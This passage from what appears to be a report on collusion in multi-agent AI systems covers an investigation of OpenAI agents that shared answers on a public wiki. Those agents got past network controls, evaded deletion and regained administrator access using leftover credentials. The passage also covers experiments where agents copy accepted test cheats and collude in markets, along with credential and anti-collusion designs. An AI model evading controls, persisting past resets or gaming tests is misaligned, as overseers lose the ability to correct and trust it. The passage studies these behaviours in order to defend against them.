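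The outside investigators had unusually good but limited access. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They could not question the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say this left out nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that some of their drafting choices took account of the need to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators.

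The transcripts seem fairly complete. When Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed they had found the agent behind six more. A bigger weakness is that people could read only a small part of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and it made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. The totals are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of what particular agents intended.

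The investigation also left out how the behaviour arose in training and nearly everything after 13 July. The history of the first board and of later events in July relies largely on OpenAI's own account.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents seem to have left messages outside the company's internal store as well. Independent investigators published about 18,000 posts that AI agents had written on public websites between May and early July 2026. On their site, collusion.wiki, the investigators trace most of the posts to DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

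The posts show that each agent had to look up facts on the web in several rounds, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first question and then a long break, but sometimes only about a minute for each later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a record of earlier questions and answers was very valuable because it let an agent prepare for the next question.

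The investigators infer that the agents were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, and that they found a way to write anyway. On 24 May they began to post useful links on the wiki. From 16 June they addressed one another directly and asked for answers, and over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits. They pooled their results, stored parts of a large education dataset and shared ways around their restrictions. One agent posted a method for getting past network controls, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked.

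A wiki administrator began deleting the pages. An agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The site also kept old versions of most edits, which let the investigators recover many of the deleted pages. A company that wants to reset its agents may therefore find that someone else owns part of their record and may delete only some of it.

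The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but strong. Many gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. The agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which would have been expensive for an outsider. People at addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the pages on 21 June, and the investigators infer that OpenAI stepped in because the posts almost stopped the next day. The investigators could not see the agents' reasoning, so they know less about motive than Wijk and colleagues did.

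They believe this was a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The tasks and dates support this view. The wiki's agents were looking up facts, and they made their last edits on 1 and 2 July, almost a week before the ExploitGym agents started their board. Their relationship to the agents on OpenAI's first internal board, which was active in the same weeks, is less clear. The two groups may have run on related models, but if they never read each other's records, they could not have passed on answers or assignments to each other.

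### The effect of one accepted cheat

These cases don't show what the same agents would have done without a shared record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, preprint, November 2026) tests this directly with coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code that merely satisfied the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

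Some agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and in practice only cheats passed. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated.

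The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect. In this experiment, whether an agent saw a cheat depended on what its teammates had done, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid set how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
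| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and no agent had asked or ordered another to cheat. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The first agents to cheat did so without an example to follow. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. When Vaid left that sentence out, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. Agents may have taken the sentence to mean that passing the tests mattered more than the rule.

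Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. For cheats that had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test, so deleting it may work better than marking it as rejected, although Vaid did not test this.

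A warning in the team's chat worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record had already marked it as accepted. This may help explain why honest agents' reports did not stop the cheating in Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents.

Vaid also tested whether cheating carries over to a new problem with an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent received only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing the agent and clearing the shared record therefore removed most of the effect, even though the notes remained. This is more encouraging than Cahyono's result for agents that kept their full histories, but the notes were written after only one problem.

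Larger groups gave mixed results. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating that spreads quickly on one task may not carry over to another.

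Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. AI models also judged which submissions counted as cheating. The experiments are good evidence that a visible, accepted violation makes further violations more likely, but do not show how often this happens in real workplaces.

### What limits on membership achieved

OpenAI's evaluation already had strict limits on membership. Each agent had its own task, sandbox and finite budget, and nobody had put the agents into a group. These limits did have some effect, since OpenAI reports that agents that could reason for longer were more likely to take part in the board. Shorter runs would probably have kept more of them away from it.

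Losing members also weakened the group. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the main leaders of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them. Activity related to Hugging Face fell sharply, more than a day before the company shut out the remaining agents. The loss of the leaders may not fully explain this drop, because the attack had also produced little information about the scorer.

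However, short lives also made some agents more useful to the group. The recruiters found that agents near the end of their budgets would do favours because they had little left to lose, whereas the theory of repeated games predicts that an agent with no future has no reason to do them. Some volunteers said in their reasoning that they wanted to help others, even though they would never see the result. This is weak evidence against the theory, since many of them thought their own tasks had already failed and so gave up almost nothing by helping. But a company still cannot assume that agents will stop cooperating just before it deletes them.

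Resets inside the sandboxes failed because some agents had saved copies of their notes on the board, to guard against restarts that sometimes lost recent work.

Events after the original leaders had gone provide the strongest evidence that the record mattered more than the members. By 13 July, the remaining agents had gained administrator access to the rebuilt Artifactory. A later wave of agents then found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents that had not belonged to the earlier group, and ran on a different internal model from its main one, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to regain administrator access.

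OpenAI's final response covered much more than the agents. On 20 July its staff disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created. Staff later took Artifactory out of the research environment. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use and training of the internal model that had led the attack.

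## Credentials and identity

The keys left in OpenAI's package store were useful to later agents because a credential usually works for whoever holds it. Deleting the agent that first received it does not cancel it. A company that dissolves a group of agents therefore has to end the group's authority separately, which requires knowing which credentials the agents hold and which accounts they have created.

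### Who, what and for whom

When a billing agent asks a company's payment system to refund a customer, the system has to establish which agent is asking (authentication), whether that agent may make refunds (authorisation), and which person or agent it is acting for (delegation). Settling one of these does not settle the others. Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to grant it. A service can also check that an agent is authorised to take an action without always learning who authorised it.

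Agents that share an account are harder to restrict, trace and shut out individually. If four agents in a billing team use one account, that account needs every permission that any of them needs. The reviewer, which should only read code, can then also change and release it. If a faulty version goes out, the log shows which account released it, but not which agent did so or who asked for it. The company also can't shut out one suspect agent without stopping the other three. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* describes a similar problem with an agent that handles expense reports through one fixed account. The log records each call to the expenses system, but not whose expenses the agent was processing.

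Many agents use a person's account. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US government's standards institute, this has quickly become a common way to give agents access to data and services. The agent impersonates the person, and nobody can later prove whether the person or the agent acted. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. This is harder when agents run on a developer's own machine, as the billing team's do. The company may have no central list of such agents, which often have the developer's permissions.

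### From issue to revocation

With separate credentials, the billing repair would begin when the developer signs in and starts the lead agent. The company's identity service would then issue the lead a credential that identifies the lead and the developer, lists the code the lead may change, and expires at a set time. Standards already cover much of this. OAuth 2.0 defines tokens that give software limited access on someone's behalf, and SPIFFE gives running programs identities that other systems can check cryptographically.

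The lead then delegates work to the coders and the reviewer. Each should receive no more authority than the lead has, and only the part its own task requires. If *P* is the set of things the lead may do and *N* is the set a helper's task requires, the helper should get

*P* ∩ *N*,

the permissions that are in both sets. Its credential should also expire no later than the lead's. One coder can then change the date module, the other can change the payment module, and the reviewer can read both. If a coder creates a helper of its own, the same rule applies again, so authority can only shrink along the chain. The credential should record the whole chain, so that the payment system can trace a request from the helper back to the developer.

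Narrowing permissions limits each agent more than it limits the group. Agents that collude can together do whatever any one of them can do. For example, a reviewer that can't edit code can ask a coder to edit it. Someone without authority can also trick an honest agent into using its own, which makes the agent a "confused deputy". According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST believes that preventing this takes several protections together, including careful delegation, minimal permissions, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

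Minimal permissions are hard to choose in advance. In the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how to set them for an agent whose actions may be unpredictable when the company deploys it. A coding agent might discover halfway through a repair that it needs access to another module. It could ask the developer for permission, but NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone sign-in prompts until they accept one. Some AI providers are working on an alternative in which the person approves a plan once, before the agent begins.

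If a group of agents completes a repair in 40 minutes and its credentials last an hour, they remain valid for 20 minutes after the group dissolves unless the company revokes them. Revocation has to reach every system that accepts them. SCIM, an existing standard for creating and removing accounts across several systems at once, could do part of this. But some services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they continue to accept a revoked token until it expires. Checking permissions only when an agent starts also delays the effect of revocation. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* describes how attackers can use such outdated permissions to move from one agent's functions to another's.

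The company also has to revoke whatever the agents made with their credentials, such as new accounts, keys and helper agents. If the lead created an administrator account during the repair, that account doesn't expire with the lead's token. Revocation doesn't recover data the agents have already copied. It also doesn't show which other agents received a credential, and agents did pass credentials to each other in July 2026.

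### One credential per task, or a standing account

Artis (2026) argues in *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* that companies' systems start thousands of short-lived agent instances a day, while managers imagine a single agent with a stable identity. Each click or scheduled job may create a new instance, and all of them often share one credential. Artis proposes tying credentials to tasks instead, so that the authority they grant ends when the task does.

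A short lifetime greatly reduces the authority that dissolved groups leave behind. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a day, each task takes five minutes and has its own credential, and nobody revokes anything. If credentials last 15 minutes, each one stays valid for ten minutes after its task. The average number of leftover credentials that work at any moment is

1,000 × 10 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 7,

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. If they last 90 days, the number is about 90,000.

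| | Standing account | One credential per task |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Permissions | Everything the role may ever need | What the current task needs |
| After the group dissolves | Works until someone revokes it | Stops working when it expires |
| In the log | All tasks appear under one name | Each action belongs to a known task |
| If the issuing service fails | Agents can usually carry on | New tasks can't start, and long ones stop at the next renewal |

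Short credential lifetimes make agents depend on the service that issues credentials. A ten-hour job with 15-minute credentials needs 39 renewals. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999³⁹, or about 3.8%. An outage of the issuing service is more serious. If it lasts an hour, every agent with a 15-minute credential stops within the first 15 minutes. If credentials last a day and expire at evenly spread times, only about 4% of agents lose theirs during that hour. The company can let agents continue without a valid credential in an emergency, but an attacker could then cause an outage to run agents without one.

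Short-lived credentials also make the service that issues them a valuable target. Whoever controls it can grant or revoke the authority of any agent in the company, so capturing it is much like capturing the template from which every new group starts. A company that adopts these credentials should require more than one person to approve changes to the service and should store its logs outside it.

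Agents can still share a short-lived credential while it is valid. Most tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, and NIST notes that companies often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A standard called DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. DPoP is a weak defence against collusion, however, because an agent that wants to help a partner can pass on the key as well, or make the request for its partner.

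Both temporary and standing credentials can be given to either a permanent or a task-bound group. A company can keep the same reviewer for a year and give it a new credential for every repair, so that the reviewer keeps its experience but has no authority between jobs. It can also replace the reviewer every day and give each replacement the password to one standing account, which makes the group's power permanent even though the group is task-bound.

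### What is in use and what is still a proposal

In a February paper, NIST asked, among many other things, whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as the agent's task. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received over 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Harold Booth and three co-authors, set out ten design principles.

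According to Biometric Update's summary, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and a log it cannot alter should record its actions. These are recommendations, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. NIST plans to test working examples in its laboratories and then publish a practice guide.

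| Mechanism | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access on someone's behalf | Existing standard |
| SPIFFE | Identities for running programs | Existing standard |
| DPoP | Tying a token to its holder's secret key | Existing standard |
| OAuth 2.1 | A revision of OAuth 2.0 | Draft, as of February |
| WIMSE | Program identities across several systems | Emerging standard |
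| Transaction Tokens | Carrying limits on authority along a chain of agents | In development |
| Agent credentials from the FIDO standards group | Tying a consumer's agent to that person's identity | Early work |
| NIST's practice guide | Worked examples for organisations | Planned |
| An ID for every agent instance | Linking an agent's actions across services | Research proposal |

A standard may exist but still be rarely used. In March 2026, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that the systems for managing identity and access were still maturing and did not yet provide the detail that people and agents expected. The existing standards also mostly help an organisation govern its own agents. Booth and colleagues did not include outside agents from untrusted sources in the first stage of NIST's project, although the October principles cover consumer as well as business uses.

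Methods for delegating authority to agents are less settled than methods for logging them in. An Internet standards draft called AIMS is meant to preserve a record of who delegated a task, what the agent may do and when its authority ends. The NHI Management Group points out that the right limits can change with the task or with what the user wants, so a list of agents and their permissions soon becomes outdated.

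### Copies, forks and replacements

A person has one body, so it is fairly easy to decide who holds a passport. An operator, however, can copy or change an agent's weights, instructions and memory. If the operator copies a trusted reviewer a hundred times, it isn't obvious whether there are a hundred trusted reviewers. If it deletes the reviewer's memory but keeps the name, as Cahyono did with the newcomers in *Sticky Collusion*, other agents may trust the name even though its holder has none of the old experience.

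Engineers often fail to distinguish a program from a running instance of it. Flanagan reports that this confusion came up at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many Internet standards. If an agent creates a subagent to do part of a job, a service may need to know which program the subagent runs on, which agent created it, or neither.

The most detailed proposal comes from Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*. They would give an ID to each instance, which they define roughly as one user's continuous conversation with a system. The ID would combine an identifier for the system with one for the instance. It would also contain or link to information such as the system's safety documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

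| Change | Treatment under the proposal |
| :- | :- |
| A user reopens a saved conversation | It keeps its old ID, or gets a new one linked to the old |
| A conversation splits into two branches | Each branch gets its own ID, linked to their common ancestor |
| A user combines several instances into one system | The combination gets a new ID, linked to those of its parts |
| A developer trains the model further | The system identifier changes and links to the earlier one |

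Agent IDs that link back to a user would help most when a group spreads its work over many agents. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user's agent creates helpers at several AI companies and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each helper's ID with its calls, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might trace the user through Internet addresses instead, though probably more slowly.

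The links are easy to break, because a user can paste the old conversation into a new instance and the AI company may not realise that the two are related. Users who run models on their own computers may have no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could look for similar inputs from the same user, but they think such intrusive checks may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

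A service must also ensure that an ID is genuine. An attacker could alter one in transit, invent one and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach a real one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can prevent much of this, but they can't ensure that the information in the ID is correct and up to date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the safety documentation for the original. Encryption and signatures also can't stop an agent from lending its ID to another agent or passing on what it obtained with the ID, which Chan and colleagues compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor.

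Copying creates a further problem for reputations. An attacker can turn one trusted agent into a hundred if every copy inherits its good record, and an operator can escape punishment by making a copy if bad records are not inherited. A registry could discourage both by passing bad records on to every descendant and counting good records only once, though this would sometimes punish a copy whose operator had fixed the fault.

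Someone still has to decide when a changed agent becomes a new one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a developer who receives a penalty for "Model A", changes its weights by 1% and releases it as "Model A.1". There is no generally accepted rule for whether the penalty should carry over to the new version. It may be more practical to attach the penalty to the developer or operator, since a company is harder to copy than a model.

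### One agent with many votes

An attacker can also use several names at once. Suppose seven honest agents are voting on whether to accept a change to the billing program, and the system gives a vote to any name that registers. If one dishonest agent registers eight names, it holds a majority of the 15 votes and can decide the outcome without the support of any honest agent.

The computer scientist John Douceur named the problem of one participant posing as many in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, a system can't rule out such attacks under realistic conditions. The system could require each identity to solve a difficult computing problem, but an attacker with eight times the computing power of the weakest honest member could solve eight in the same time. If the identities did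 not have to take the test simultaneously, one computer could pass it for any number of them, one after another.

Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers leaves the same weakness. If three members can together admit a new one, an attacker that gets three identities accepted can admit as many more as it likes.

Charging for names can make an attack unprofitable. To outvote *h* honest members, an attacker needs *h* + 1 names, which cost (*h* + 1)*c* if each name costs *c*. If forcing the change through is worth 40 points to the attacker, the eight names in the example must cost more than 5 points each. But that fee might also keep out a small company with one honest agent, and a rich attacker with more to gain could still afford it.

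A company that governs all its agents already has a central authority in its identity service. However, an orchestrator with permission to create agents might create eight reviewers that vote its way. The company can prevent this by counting votes only from reviewers the identity service has appointed, or by counting one vote per responsible person instead of one per agent.

No such authority exists in open environments, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that safeguards depend on. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifiers that agents generate cryptographically, without a central provider. These can guarantee that no two agents have the same identifier, but a Sybil attack involves one agent with many identifiers. Cryptography alone doesn't solve Douceur's problem, because an agent can create another identifier with almost no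 resources.

### Cheap names and bad reputations

An agent that uses only one name at a time can still cheat, abandon the name and return under another. The researchers Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Suppose cheating gains an agent 4 points, after which everyone refuses to trust its name. If a new name costs *c*, the agent can always escape by paying *c*, so it gains

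4 − *c*

overall. Whenever a new name costs less than 4, a bad reputation does not deter cheating, however severely others would punish the old name.

One defence is to distrust every newcomer. Suppose agents with good records earn 6 points in each round and newcomers earn 2, and that there is a 0.9 chance of another round after each one. A cheat that returns as a newcomer for one round loses 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points on average, which is less than it gained. If newcomers must wait two rounds before others trust them, the expected loss is

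(0.9 × 4) + (0.81 × 4) = 6.84,

and cheating no longer pays.

Honest newcomers face the same disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick found that, when players can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues". This is a particular problem for task-bound groups because their members are always newcomers, and agents in a group that dissolves after two rounds never earn anyone's trust. A company may accept this for code reviews, where distrust only means checking everything again, but it gives up much of the saving that trusted agents could bring.

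The calculation assumes that someone cares about the points. A deployed language model may not care about its reputation, so a bad reputation probably has more effect on the operator that chooses the model and hopes to sell its services.

### Blame and recognition

Durable identities are most clearly useful after something has gone wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which let it restrict or stop a program that is causing trouble. If someone finds a fault in the billing program six months later, a durable ID lets the company find every other change the same reviewer approved. In comments to NIST reported by Andy Kotz, two industry coalitions argued that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. Otherwise, they expect people to lose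 trust in purchases made by agents.

But recognising agents also helps colluders. In the pool of 20 agents with changing partners, a lasting public record made it worthwhile to stay silent, because all the others could punish an agent that had betrayed a partner. That agent may be an honest one that reported the collusion. If it loses less by returning under a new name than it gained by reporting, the colluders can't deter it. Names that are easy to replace therefore protect honest reporters from colluders, just as they protect cheats from the company.

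Idowu and colleagues describe the same conflict in human markets, where openness helps expose corruption but can also let firms check that their rivals are keeping prices high. In one case, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to, because such announcements could signal a plan to rivals. Sealed bids also limit what rivals can see, so a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without the others noticing at once.

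A company can get most of both benefits by showing different identities to different observers. Its registry could record that the same reviewer worked on forty repairs, while the other agents saw a new name for it each time. The company could still trace a bad approval, but a coder could not tell whether this was the reviewer that had helped it last week. Chan and colleagues allow for such selective disclosure, though mainly to protect users.

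*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that detecting risks that arise between agents may require the agents to see one another's identifiers. A coding agent might notice, for example, that its colleagues keep getting requests for passwords from the same outside agent. But an identifier can simply show that an AI agent is involved, without specifying which one. A reviewing agent could therefore prove to a coding agent that it has permission to review and has passed certain tests, without revealing whether the two have met before.

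Hiding agents' names offers weak protection if they can identify one another in other ways. They might recognise another agent's writing style, leave a private mark in the code, or sign messages with their own keys, as some agents did on OpenAI's message board. If a company changes its agents' names but leaves them shared storage, they may still create lasting identities for themselves.

Recognition also matters less when agents do not need to trust a particular partner. Cahyono's agents often kept accepting unchecked work from a newcomer, and agents in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's naming game agreed on letters without knowing whom they were playing. The case for hiding agents' names from each other comes mostly from game theory and human markets, and these experiments suggest that hiding them would not stop every kind of collusion. For a company's own agents, names that only auditors can link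 over time still look like a good compromise, since they add little burden and preserve the evidence needed to assign blame.

### Privacy and central power

Outside a single company, a durable agent ID can expose the person behind it. Flanagan gives the example of someone who has an agent book a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request would reveal much more than a history of visited airline websites. If several services can recognise the same agent, they could combine what they know about the person, even if the ID did not contain the person's name, much as advertisers follow people across websites.

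Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of these dangers in their own proposal. The times and details in an incident report could identify a user. Attackers might steal the database that links IDs to accounts, or a government might force an AI company to hand it over. Services could rank people by their agents' records and unfairly turn some away. Advertisers and political groups could learn which agents to target in order to influence their users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal the IDs themselves, and that systems that rely on certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for digital identities) inherit the known weaknesses of those authorities.

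A registry also gives power to whoever runs it. If banks and online shops required an ID, people who run their own agents might have to rent one from a large AI company or go without those services. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic issuing service like Let's Encrypt, which provides security certificates for websites. This would keep access open, but it would also make it easy again to replace an ID that has a bad reputation, so a bad reputation would deter less.

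Friedman and Resnick proposed a way around part of this conflict. A trusted issuer would give each person one free, permanent name per market, using encryption to avoid learning which name belonged to whom. A cheat could not return to a market under a new name, and a person's names in different markets would remain unconnected. For AI agents, the name would have to belong to the person or company responsible, because otherwise anyone could get more names by creating more agents. The issuer would also need a reliable way to tell whether two applicants were different people, and checking this could create a new privacy problem.

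The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether agent ID systems would be effective or practical at scale. Chan and colleagues themselves recommend only limited trials, in areas such as large payments and contact with people. They think agents without an ID should still have access to services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests.

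These objections matter less for agents that work entirely inside one company, which already controls them and can read their logs. They matter most where agents from many owners interact without a common authority, which is also where it is hardest to prevent Sybil attacks and names that are easy to replace.

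## Rules, reporting and sanctions inside agent groups

A company that can tell which agent broke a rule must still decide what to do with that agent and how to catch future violations. Competition authorities have long faced the same questions with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree not to compete. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people use against collusion into five types and propose a version of each for AI agents. Their paper doesn't test these proposals, but other researchers have tried several of the methods in simulated markets and robot teams.

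### Five families of measures

Sanctions try to deter collusion with penalties that outweigh the gains. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for fixing prices. Instead of fining a colluding agent, a platform could lower its score, take away a tool, or exclude it. Idowu and colleagues describe three degrees of exclusion: keeping the agent away from valuable work, removing it for a fixed time, and barring it permanently.

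Leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel that confesses. MAN revealed a cartel of truck makers and so avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. An AI platform could likewise give immunity to the first agent that reports a scheme, and partial immunity to those that report later. It could also add agents whose only goal is to find collusion. But agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

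Monitoring relies on logs, overseers and random audits. An auditor can replay an episode with some messages removed to see whether the AI agents still coordinate. The result is hard to interpret, because agents with the same training may act alike without coordinating.

Market design affects how easy it is to collude. France's three mobile operators avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, and then launched their own low-cost brands. For AI agents, a designer could add new agents, delay information about rivals, or have all agents choose before seeing one another's choices.

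Governance covers the people and procedures around the agents. For example, the team that tunes agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

| Family | Does it need a lasting group? | Does it need a lasting identity? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sanctions | No | Yes for exclusion and rising penalties, no for a penalty taken during the task |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | No | Only until someone has settled the reward and the penalties |
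| Monitoring | No for a single breach, usually yes for statistical patterns | Only in the auditor's records |
| Market design | No, and it often works by breaking groups up | No, and changing names can help |
| Governance | No, although rotation needs a role that continues | Yes for the people and companies responsible |

A company can therefore use most of these measures on task-bound groups. Even statistical monitoring may work if the company pools the records of many short-lived groups that started from the same template. However, the measures can interfere with one another. Changing agents' names often breaks up partnerships but can also help an offender escape exclusion. Restricting messages makes schemes harder to plan and to report.

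### A written ban and an enforced rule

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule that agents only read with a rule that software enforces. The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Each of the two AI firms could make up to 100 units per round across its two products. The firms were told to maximise long-run profit. They saw up to 30 past rounds and kept notes, but could not send messages.

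The experiment follows one from 2024 by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product was

*P* = 100 − *Q* ÷ 2,

where *Q* is the total number of units the two firms made. Suppose one firm can make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each leaves one product to its rival, it makes 60 units of its cheaper product, sells them at 70 instead of 63, and earns 1,800. A firm that breaks this arrangement gains only 200 in that round. By the formula for repeated games used earlier, the arrangement holds if the chance of another round is at least

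200 ÷ (2,000 − 1,444) ≈ 0.36.

Dividing the market in this way requires no messages, because each firm can see what the other produces.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured market division by concentration and by how unevenly each firm divides its output between the products. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 for an even split between two firms and 1 when one firm sells everything. They compared both measures with the competitive result and gave each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the example above, complete division raises concentration from the competitive level of 0.54 to 1, an 86% increase that is enough for tier 4.

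The market ran under three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rule about collusion. In the second, a notice in the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring. The third used a governance graph, a public file that lists each status a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended, with a route back from each.

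Each round, a program called the Oracle checked the market data against fixed thresholds, without using a language model. It checked for signs such as one firm dominating a product or both firms sharply changing output in the same direction. A second program, the Controller, then applied a penalty if the graph allowed it and recorded the step in a permanent log. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. Each firm received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. Suspension forced a firm's production to zero, but otherwise the enforcement software did not change the quantities firms chose.

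In theory, a penalty deters collusion if

*p* × *S* ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* is its size. Dividing the market in the example earns an extra 356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters the firm only if the firm expects at least a 56% chance of paying it. With a 75% fine, a 26% chance is enough.

The experiment paired each of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself and with the other two. Each regime had 90 runs.

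| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rule lowered the average tier for all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and with two GPT-5 Mini firms the average tier was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). In Keppo and colleagues' pricing test, by contrast, a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5 Mini's prices down almost to cost. The Cournot ban on specialising may have been harder to follow because firms were also told to maximise their own profit, which gave each a reason unrelated to collusion to make more of its cheaper product.

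The existence of penalties alone did not make the agents comply. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one of these. The first sanction took effect around round five on average, so a group that dissolved after three or four rounds would often have escaped sanction.

This is good evidence that the whole package reduced market division, but it doesn't show how much the fines contributed. The notices also included an instruction to diversify every round, while the written ban never changed. A regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. It is unclear whether buyers benefited, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report lower profits rather than lower prices, and the fines account for part of the fall in profits.

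They also worry that firms could learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without really competing. The rules allowed relief from penalties only if concentration was 0.65 or less, and with the costs in the example, the average under the enforced rule works out at about 0.63. This may mean the firms competed only as much as they had to, but the runs varied widely, so it could be a coincidence.

Oversight may also work less well when agents can talk or are in a hurry. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets in which both buyers and sellers post offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another. Oversight could reduce collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure could still coordinate prices. Sellers that colluded more often earned less overall, so an overseer that looks only for unusually high profits could miss them. A fine based on profit would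 also be small in these cases, which is a good reason to set a minimum fine.

### One hundred agents and a faulty proof checker

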